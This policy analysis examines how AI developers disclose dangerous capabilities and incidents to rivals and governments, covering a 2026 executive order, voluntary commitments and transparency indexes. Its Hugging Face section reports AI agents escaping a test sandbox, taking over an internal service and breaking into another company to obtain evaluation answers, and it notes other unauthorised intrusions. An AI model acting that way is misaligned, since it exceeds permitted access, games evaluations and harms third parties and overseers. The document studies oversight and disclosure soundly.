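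This protection lapsed when the Act expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026, after which it will need another renewal. The Act is also too narrow to cover much AI safety information. It would cover a software flaw that a model had found, but probably not a warning that the model could find such flaws or help design a toxin.

Lawfare has suggested using the cybersecurity exemption as a model for AI. A bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July 2026 would exempt AI companies that share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Earlier that year, at one stage of the negotiations over the annual defence policy bill, senators had secured a narrow exemption in it, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

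### When information makes a race more dangerous

Even if the law allowed companies to tell each other everything, some sharing could do harm. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman made this argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), using a simple model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety.
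3. The fastest team wins. Its AI is safe with a probability equal to the safety level it chose. Otherwise there is a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, it gets 1 minus its "enmity", a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much it minds losing.

Suppose there are two teams, the maximum capability is 2, and enmity is 1, which means that losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. The result depends on what the teams know when they choose.

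| What each team knows | Safety the winner chooses | Average risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Only its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 42% |

The last row shows why knowledge can be dangerous. If the leader is ahead by 0.1, any safety level above 0.1 means the other team could overtake it by abandoning safety altogether. The leader therefore chooses 0.1, and the risk of disaster is 90%. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe, but close races are common enough to raise the average risk.

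AI companies already know roughly how capable their own models are, so only the last two rows are relevant to whether they should tell each other. The difference between those rows is fairly small, and it can reverse. If the maximum capability is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when it knows both. A team that cares less about losing has less reason to take a desperate risk to overtake a leader, and a leader that knows it is well ahead can slow down. The model therefore supports a warning that sharing news of progress can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that sharing usually is.

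The model also leaves out a lot. It assumes one race with one winner, in which each team chooses its safety level once and can't make agreements with other teams or punish them. Real companies release AI models every few months and see how their rivals' models perform, so they already know much of what the model treats as secret. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race that runs over many rounds. It found that when a team can win quickly, teams that ignore safety tend to come first, at a cost to society. In a longer race, society would benefit under some conditions if teams took more risks. News of a rival's progress is thus likely to be most dangerous when companies believe the finish is close.

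### Sharing methods without sharing progress

In the race model, each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. Suppose the teams share safety methods that halve this reduction. With a maximum capability of 2, an enmity of 1 and both capabilities known, the leader can now maintain a safety level of twice its lead, and the average risk falls from 42% to 23%. Unlike information about progress, which lets a company see how close its rival is, shared methods let every company take precautions with less loss of speed, even if the companies remain just as competitive.

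*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) relies on this difference when it argues that other companies can adopt safety techniques once someone publishes them. It also concedes that Anthropic has more influence of this kind when it leads the field, and that leading speeds everyone up. Methods and progress are sometimes hard to separate. Training models on human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell.

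A warning about a dangerous capability contains some of both. The company with the flaw-finding model could limit what it reveals in January by giving its rivals a test for the ability without saying how its own model scored. The rivals could then check their own models and prepare safeguards. They might guess why the company had suddenly written such a test, but they would learn less than from an announcement like the one Anthropic and OpenAI made about cryptography in December 2026. Every competitor learned from it that such discoveries were possible.

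If the company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, the agreement covers a warning of this kind, because offensive hacking is a capability of concern. Google and Microsoft, which make widely used browsers and operating systems, would be among the recipients, and the agreement would also let them use the warning to find and repair flaws in their own systems. However, the company would not have to send the warning, and software makers outside the Forum would not receive it.

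## What governments can learn about models before release

Software makers outside the Frontier Model Forum could still hear about the flaw-finding model from a government agency, which can pass on a company's warning without being its competitor. But the agency has to learn about the model first, and in Britain and the United States that has depended mostly on companies agreeing to tell the agency.

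### How secrecy weakens oversight

The argument that secrecy weakens government oversight has five parts:

1. Officials can't tell which models need their attention.
2. They can't compare one company's precautions with another's.
3. They learn of a danger only after the company has started using the model internally.
4. They write rules for older models, because those are the ones they know about.
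5. They can't warn the people whom a new model puts at risk.

Few companies build frontier models, so officials know which companies to watch, but they may not know which models to ask about. In July 2026 a research prototype at OpenAI played the main part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had never meant to release the prototype, so a review that starts when a company plans a release would have missed it. The public heard of the prototype only because of the break-in.

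Officials can compare models that are already on sale by testing them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and other models carry out long simulated cyberattacks. Companies' precautions are harder to compare from outside, because no test of a released model can show how well a company guards its weights or how closely it monitors its staff's use of a stronger model.

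The claim about timing has the strongest support. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. Harm can come even sooner, as when OpenAI's prototype broke into Hugging Face while still being tested.

Secrecy only partly explains outdated rules. President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models eight weeks after the Mythos announcement. The order covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, the danger that Mythos had just made famous. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a toxin but was poor at hacking. Developers had been publishing tests for biological risks for years, so officials knew of that danger when they left it out.

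Officials can pass on a developer's warning about a danger only if the developer has understood what it found. OpenAI, for example, overlooked signs of trouble for weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

Sceptics reply that governments lack the staff to use more information. PYMNTS quotes Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, who said the Trump administration had done "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work". The shortage is a serious problem when officials have to judge whether a safeguard works, because that takes specialists. It matters less for warnings, because the company has already done the analysis and the agency mainly has to work out whom to tell. Governments also tend to hire for problems they know about. A shortage of staff is therefore a good argument against sending an agency hundreds of routine reports, but it does little to justify withholding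 a warning about a serious danger.

### Access by agreement

Governments first got pre-release access to models by asking developers for it. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Britain's new AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, was to carry out the tests. The agreement wasn't legally binding. In April 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had still not given the institute pre-release access, although Google DeepMind had given some.

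The memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024 were more specific, providing for access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the American and British institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1, before each was released. Written terms with a named agency seem to have worked better than a general promise at a summit. But the institutes were new in early 2024 and needed time to hire testers, so the companies may not deserve all the blame for the slow start.

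The Trump administration has kept the American institute and renamed it twice. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI have made models available for testing before deployment since 2024, and many other leading developers began to do the same in May 2026. The think tank concludes that the government can protect the public without the power to compel companies.

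In the voluntary testing agreements, "before deployment" means before customers get the model, so a company can use it internally for months without offering it for testing. Officials with access to a model can measure what it can do, but they can't learn from it how well the company protects its weights, what went wrong during training or which other models the company has. A developer that doesn't want officials to see a model can decline to take part.

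### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The executive order that followed the Mythos announcement gave the US government a second route to unreleased models. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the full text. It gave several departments 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests, to measure how good AI models are at hacking.
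2. They set a threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are above it. These are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

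Every step is optional for the developer. The order describes what developers "would be able to" do, and it rules out using this process to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The order also sets thirty days as the maximum period of access, so a developer that gives one day's access still takes part.

The government's access depends on a planned release. A developer may ask about any model under development, but the 30 days run up to the date it plans to give the model to trusted partners. OpenAI's prototype had no such date. The order therefore sets no time when officials can expect access to a model intended only for internal use, however dangerous the model is.

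Even for models heading for release, the length of the access period matters a lot. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, a May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. The table applies each limit to Mythos Preview, assuming that the order had already existed and that Anthropic had released the model to partners on the day of its announcement.

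| Maximum access | Earliest start | Compared with the start of internal use |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (May draft) | 7 January | 48 days before |
| 30 days (signed order) | 8 March | 12 days after |
| 14 days (industry request) | 24 March | 28 days after |

Only the 90-day limit would have let officials see the model before Anthropic's staff began using it for their work. In early January the model may not have been ready to test, but officials would have known it was coming.

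The order partly addresses developers' fear of leaks by requiring the government to keep what it receives confidential, including by protecting it against disloyal staff. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on some other law. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advises developers to weigh the consequences for their intellectual property and competitive position before taking part.

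The order also set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, where government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can voluntarily work together. It checks reported flaws, decides which are most urgent and helps distribute repairs. For a model that finds flaws, the clearinghouse may be more useful than the access period because it doesn't have to wait for a release.

### The unpublished framework

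The details of pre-release access are in a framework that the administration finished by its 1 August deadline. An official confirmed this but wouldn't describe the contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). The White House also wouldn't say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026).

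Later that month, the NSA's deputy director discussed the testing programme without naming the companies in it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency wants access to "all" models, which goes well beyond the order's invitation to provide access to covered ones.

In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials had shown it to selected technology companies but had generally left out smaller and open-source developers. This lets the selected companies plan their releases around rules that other developers have to guess.

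The White House's framework for testing AI models was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal website Lawfare. The White House doesn't appear to have published it since. Conner lists several things that outsiders still don't know, including which models the framework covers and whether participating companies may also share their models with foreign governments. If they may not, Britain's institute could lose pre-release access to American models.

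There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models to get a particular score on a published test, and hostile governments could learn which abilities worry American officials. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure, including how long a review takes, who sees the results and what happens if officials are alarmed. Wang and colleagues could score companies against the 2023 White House commitments because anyone could read them. Nobody outside the selected group can score companies against the framework, and the public can't tell whether a company has ignored it.

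### Whether it works as licensing

Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and argues this at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026). The argument is based mainly on two events in June.

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the version open to the public. However, the measure took Anthropic's models offline for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had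 approved a broad launch.

Conner infers that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took much the same view of the order, calling it an involuntary system of preapproval. The criticism comes from both the right-leaning foundation and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, so it isn't simply partisan.

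Just Security, a legal website, points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a permit system without authority from Congress, and predicts that courts would quickly stop it if it tried. But the government didn't need a permit system to take Anthropic's models offline, because it used export controls that already existed for other purposes.

The order does not formally require a licence, so OpenAI could have opened GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking it. But OpenAI had just watched the government take a rival's product off the market, which gave it good reason to ask first and wait for the answer. This delayed OpenAI by at least 12 days, much as waiting for a licence would have. A drug company waiting for a licence, however, knows the standard it has to meet and can challenge a refusal. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the administration's approach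 as case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

This evidence is limited because both events took place before the framework was finished. They show how the administration behaves under pressure rather than what the framework contains. There is also no direct evidence of why OpenAI agreed. The company described the request as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government, and it may have shared officials' concerns. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

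Pressure of this kind could lead companies to share either more or less with the government. A developer that surprises officials with a powerful model risks having its launch blocked, which is a reason to brief them early. But if a briefing can lead to a delay, a developer may postpone the briefing until just before release, or keep its best model for internal use and never offer it for review. Keeping the best model internal would be worse for oversight than having no framework, because officials would see only the weaker models.

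### The Hugging Face incident

The Hugging Face break-in is a test case for what a company tells others when something goes wrong with an unreleased model. OpenAI's models were being evaluated on hacking ability in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the evaluation. The dates below come mostly from the technical report OpenAI later published.

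| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices AI agents exchanging messages and getting internet access that the rules forbid |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a hacking test, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and OpenAI shuts it down |
| 6 July | OpenAI tells the maker of the service's software about a flaw that the agents had used |
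| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI works out that its models were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened, telling the victim within about a day of detecting the activity and the public a day later. But eight weeks had passed since a team first saw agents break the rules. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the agents' messages to each other meant.

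OpenAI was therefore not hiding a break-in it knew about. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in August, reports that the company contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether OpenAI itself was affected by the attack. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details. It made the connection only when it heard that they had already been cancelled because the attackers had used them.

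Hugging Face told the authorities about the intrusion before OpenAI, the developer, knew that it was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous AI system, which the company had already reported to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face also promised to contact any affected customers or partners "as required".

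OpenAI's own duty is less clear. OpenAI (2026) said it was publishing early findings to help defenders. It cited no legal duty and mentioned no report to a government agency. California already required reports of some serious AI incidents by then, but this one may or may not have qualified. As OpenAI presented it, the public disclosure was voluntary.

OpenAI also controlled how much it disclosed and when. In its first announcement, it mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested a product on its way to customers. A week later, it said this was an internal prototype that it had never intended to release and had since deactivated. During that week, executives at other AI companies demanded more details, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date (Fortune, 2026). A Hugging Face blog post about the incident did not name the software through which the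 agents had reached the internet, which Fortune (2026) saw as a reason for OpenAI and any other organisation involved to provide more details. OpenAI eventually published a long and often unflattering account, and it invited METR and Redwood Research to publish their own.

A duty to tell the government might have prevented the break-in, but if OpenAI had reported the trouble on 5 July, officials would have had less than a week to act. They might have warned Hugging Face if the report had mentioned that in May, agents doing other work at OpenAI had used Hugging Face login tokens they found exposed online. Officials might also have asked whether it was safe to resume the tests on 7 July, which could have stopped the intrusion, but OpenAI's own staff were in a better position to ask that and didn't.

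In October the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance for such cases, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence". It defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that break the operator's rules or security measures. The events of 5 July would probably have counted, even though no outsider had yet been harmed. The guidance recommends coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly, but all ten of its practices are voluntary.

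### The cryptography disclosure

Five months later, the government learned before the public did that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had found weaknesses in internet cryptography. The weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed, so anyone with a good enough model might find them too. They don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers.

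The early notice gave officials time to act. On 2 December the NSA, citing private disclosures from AI companies, called for an immediate acceleration of the move to post-quantum standards. Eight large technology companies supported the call. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement. They had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening the safeguards on their internal and commercial models to prevent the models from helping anyone develop similar attacks. They also brought forward the conversion of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

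By the standard of the five-part argument, voluntary disclosure succeeded here. Officials learned of a danger from unreleased models, could have their own cryptographers assess it, and warned those at risk before any known attack. The public fared less well. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages that left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. Two days later the NSA urged everyone to adopt post-quantum standards faster, while a separate government statement that day said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply.

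Telling officials early doesn't ensure that the public gets a clear account. Some confusion was probably unavoidable, because an exact account of the weaknesses would have helped attackers. But the companies and the government had been discussing "what to disclose and when" and could have released a joint explanation on 2 December instead of 5 December.

Anthropic had been more open in July about a less dangerous discovery. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail, one on a proposed signature scheme and one on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The company therefore seems to publish less when publication could do more harm, as a sensible disclosure rule would require. But Anthropic made that judgement itself in both cases, with the government's advice in the second.

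### Why the two cases differed

OpenAI was involved in both cases, so a difference in companies' attitudes to openness can't fully explain why one went better. The nature of the discoveries explains more. Anthropic and OpenAI were deliberately testing their models' cryptographic abilities, and their researchers would recognise an important result. Before the Hugging Face break-in, the warning signs were odd behaviour and security alerts, which staff had to interpret. Disclosure rules only work once someone inside the company recognises that there is something to disclose.

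Reputation and liability also gave less incentive to disclose the break-in than the old flaw in mathematics. Breaking into another company is embarrassing and could lead to lawsuits, while finding the flaw was an impressive achievement and nobody's fault. OpenAI still disclosed the break-in promptly once it understood what had happened, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and told the police, so the facts might have come out anyway.

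Telling the government about the vulnerable cryptography also served the companies' own interests, because they use it like everyone else and couldn't replace it across the internet on their own. The NSA was an obvious agency to tell because it had the expertise to check the result and the authority to make others listen. No agency was as obvious a choice for reports of agents misbehaving in a test.

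The political setting had also changed. According to Caputo and colleagues, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked responsible behaviour by the companies to the accord they had signed at the White House in September. The companies' statement doesn't mention the accord. They may have told the government because of the accord or because of the export controls in June, or they might have done so anyway. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

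The cryptography case is also little help in estimating how often companies stay silent, because a company that made a similar discovery and told nobody would leave no public record. It is good evidence that voluntary disclosure can work when a danger is clear and the developer gains from sharing it. The Hugging Face case is closer to the early, ambiguous signs of trouble that reflect badly on a company, which officials most need to hear about and are least likely to be told about in time.

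### The flaw-finding model before its release

Suppose the company with the flaw-finding model is American and discovers the ability in January, with Executive Order 14409 in force. The order suits this model better than any earlier arrangement because the classified benchmark measures hacking ability. The company can ask the NSA that month whether the model is covered, which it can't work out alone because the threshold is secret.

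If the company doesn't ask, nothing happens. If it takes part, offers only the access that the order describes, and first releases the model to partners on 1 June, officials see the model from 2 May at the earliest. By then the company's engineers have been using it for about four months. The company could let officials see the model earlier by giving it to trusted partners sooner, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A company that feared a delay like the one OpenAI faced might give it to them later.

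The company could also report the individual flaws without mentioning the model. In January it would send them to the software makers or the government's clearinghouse, much as OpenAI told a supplier about a flaw on 6 July. The makers could then start repairs, which would remove much of the immediate danger. But officials wouldn't learn that a model can now find such flaws in large numbers, so they would have no reason to prepare for criminals getting a similar model. An unusual run of excellent reports from one AI company might make them suspect that such a model exists.

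The best outcome would follow the pattern of the cryptography disclosure. The company would tell the NSA about the model in January, the agency would protect government networks, and the makers of the software would learn of the flaws in confidence. The order doesn't prevent this, and the company might win government customers by doing it. But the order provides no penalty if the company waits until May or tells nobody before June.

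## Promises made after 2023 and how companies kept them

Under Executive Order 14409, the company with the flaw-finding model can choose whether to tell officials about it in January. Even if the company had promised to tell them, officials would need to know how far to rely on that promise. A reliable promise is specific enough for people to agree on whether the company has kept it. Outsiders can see whether it has, breaking the promise leaves the company worse off, and the promise still applies if rivals do less.

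Companies have good reason to avoid promises like that, because precise promises are easier to break. The 2023 White House commitments were mostly vague, and Wang and colleagues found public evidence for only about half of what they looked for. Several later promises have been more specific, but none does well on all four tests.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. They included Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea, Zhipu of China and xAI, which had not joined the White House agreement. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists further signers up to 7 February 2025, for a total of 20.

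In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by AGORA, each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, and the text makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue to develop or deploy such models.

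Each company could choose its own thresholds. Tech Monitor noted at the time that the signers had not agreed on a common, precise definition, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different thresholds.

The Seoul text also closes a gap in the 2023 commitments, which let companies withhold sensitive results from the public without sharing them in any other way. At Seoul, companies kept the right to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to an extent that outweighed the benefit to society. But they agreed that they should still share the details with trusted parties, including their home governments, "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company.

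The promise to publish a framework was easy to check because it specified a document and a date. In March 2025, a month after the deadline at the French summit, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a published framework, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which had published theirs that February. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its own devices. METR's updated study still counted twelve companies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

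Twelve of the 20 companies published frameworks, a much better result than under the 2023 commitments, where two of 16 could show they had shared non-public information with government. The Seoul summit did not prompt all twelve frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before it, but it may have prompted some of the other nine.

Some of the published frameworks also lacked things the signers had promised. METR's December study found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all three. By this count, six of the 20 signers had published everything they promised on thresholds and halting under the Seoul commitments.

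The commitments carry no penalty for companies that break them, and the governments that had arranged them were in a weak position to shame those that missed the deadline. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute observes that speakers at the French summit emphasised AI's benefits over its risks, which put the future of the Seoul goals in doubt.

### Late and missing model cards

At Seoul, companies also reaffirmed that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but set no deadline. Three disputes in 2025 were about how soon a report has to appear and which models need one.

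| Model | Released | Model card published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

Google told the news site TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a model card when the model became generally available. It published one about two months earlier than that. Critics found the card thin, and it did not mention Google's safety framework. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. It also told *Time* that it had given the model to Britain's AI Security Institute only after the March release.

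Google's defence is weak under the 2023 commitments, which require a report for significant "public releases" and make no exception for experiments. From March, anyone could use the model, and it was among the most capable in the world. But neither the 2023 text nor the Seoul text gives a deadline, so Google could say that it was slow but did not break a promise.

OpenAI replied that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and therefore needed no system card. Its head of safety systems later added that the model was not more intelligent than OpenAI's o3. This position fits the wording of the promises, since the Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the 2023 text is just as narrow. A company can therefore keep its word without publishing a system card for a major product, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, which was a major product for programmers.

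The clearest breach was xAI's. In February 2025 it published a draft framework and said it would release an updated version within three months. TechCrunch reported that the date passed without acknowledgement on xAI's official channels. xAI released the new version on 20 August, 102 days late, on the same day as the model card for Grok 4. When researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for launching Grok 4 without a card, its safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but nobody outside xAI could check this until the card came out.

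There is little sign that the delay hurt xAI. Five days after Grok 4 launched, the Department of Defense announced that xAI, like Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, would get a contract worth up to $200 million. Criticism from researchers at rival companies may have led xAI to publish the model card sooner, but xAI might have published it in August anyway.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

Several companies have reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones. OpenAI added such a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and ensure it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

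Anthropic put a similar clause in a footnote to the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in October 2024. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic wrote, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It would then acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 is broader and has fewer conditions. The company's adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

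Meta bases its thresholds on whether its AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, according to an excerpt that METR reproduces. If a rival's model already offers an attacker the same help, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the catastrophe and may fall below the threshold.

The argument for these clauses is that one company's caution achieves little when others are careless. A criminal who wants help making a toxin needs only one model without safeguards, so safeguards on another model may inconvenience honest users without stopping the criminal. The cautious company could also lose customers and influence to a careless competitor.

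This reasoning works for dangers from customers but is much weaker for dangers from the model itself. If a rival's AI agents break out of a test and attack another company, a second group of agents doing the same would cause no less harm. The clauses also reinforce one another. If four companies each promise strong safeguards unless a competitor has weaker ones, a careless fifth company can release all four from their promises. Each company that then lowers its safeguards gives the others a further reason to lower theirs.

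### How companies revised their frameworks

All twelve frameworks in METR's study provide for updates, and the Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons. Some revision is sensible, because a company that wrote its rules in 2023 could not have foreseen the models of 2026. Revision becomes a problem when a company loosens a rule just as the rule starts to restrict what it can do.

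Companies have both loosened and tightened their commitments. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk when it revised its framework in April 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation, a closely related danger, to its framework that September. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under a stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic announced the change, but the timing suggests that the company would otherwise have struggled to meet the standard.

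Anthropic made a larger revision in February 2026. Its policy had originally committed it not to train more dangerous models without adequate safeguards ready. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves much of the stricter material into the second group. The promise to stop did not hold when rivals kept going. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

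The same revision strengthened Anthropic's promises on disclosure. The company promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a roadmap of its safety goals. A regular report can cover a model between releases, which a system card does not. The revision also removed a promise about what Anthropic would refuse to do, but the new disclosure promises are easier to check, since anyone can see whether a report has appeared.

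### Two indexes that moved in opposite directions

Two groups of researchers regularly score what the companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the models. Companies could submit their own reports, and the researchers compiled the information for those that did not. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

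The fall in scores exaggerates how much companies changed, because the researchers also introduced harder indicators and scored several secretive companies for the first time. But scores also fell sharply for companies in both editions, with Meta dropping from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Meta had published no technical report for its Llama 4 models, which was a step back from its earlier practice.

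The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, publishes the AI Safety Index. A panel of independent experts grades companies from A to F, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The grades rose slightly during 2025.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
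| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |

The two results are compatible because the indexes measure different things. Much of the Transparency Index concerns how companies build their models, which they have strong commercial reasons to hide. The Safety Index gives more weight to frameworks, testing and governance, where a company can raise its grade by publishing a policy. Companies may therefore have become more secretive about their models while writing more about safety.

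Like the scores for the 2023 commitments, the two indexes cannot show whether a company does what its documents describe. The experts' grades also involve judgement, so a move from C to C+ could come from a change in the panel or the questions.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 voluntary commitments, did not sign it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the companies' leaders had drafted the principles themselves.

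The signers agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as they should, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also prevent models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
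2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The passage on hacking followed a series of incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission, as well as testing incidents at Meta and OpenAI. The companies had disclosed these incidents themselves.

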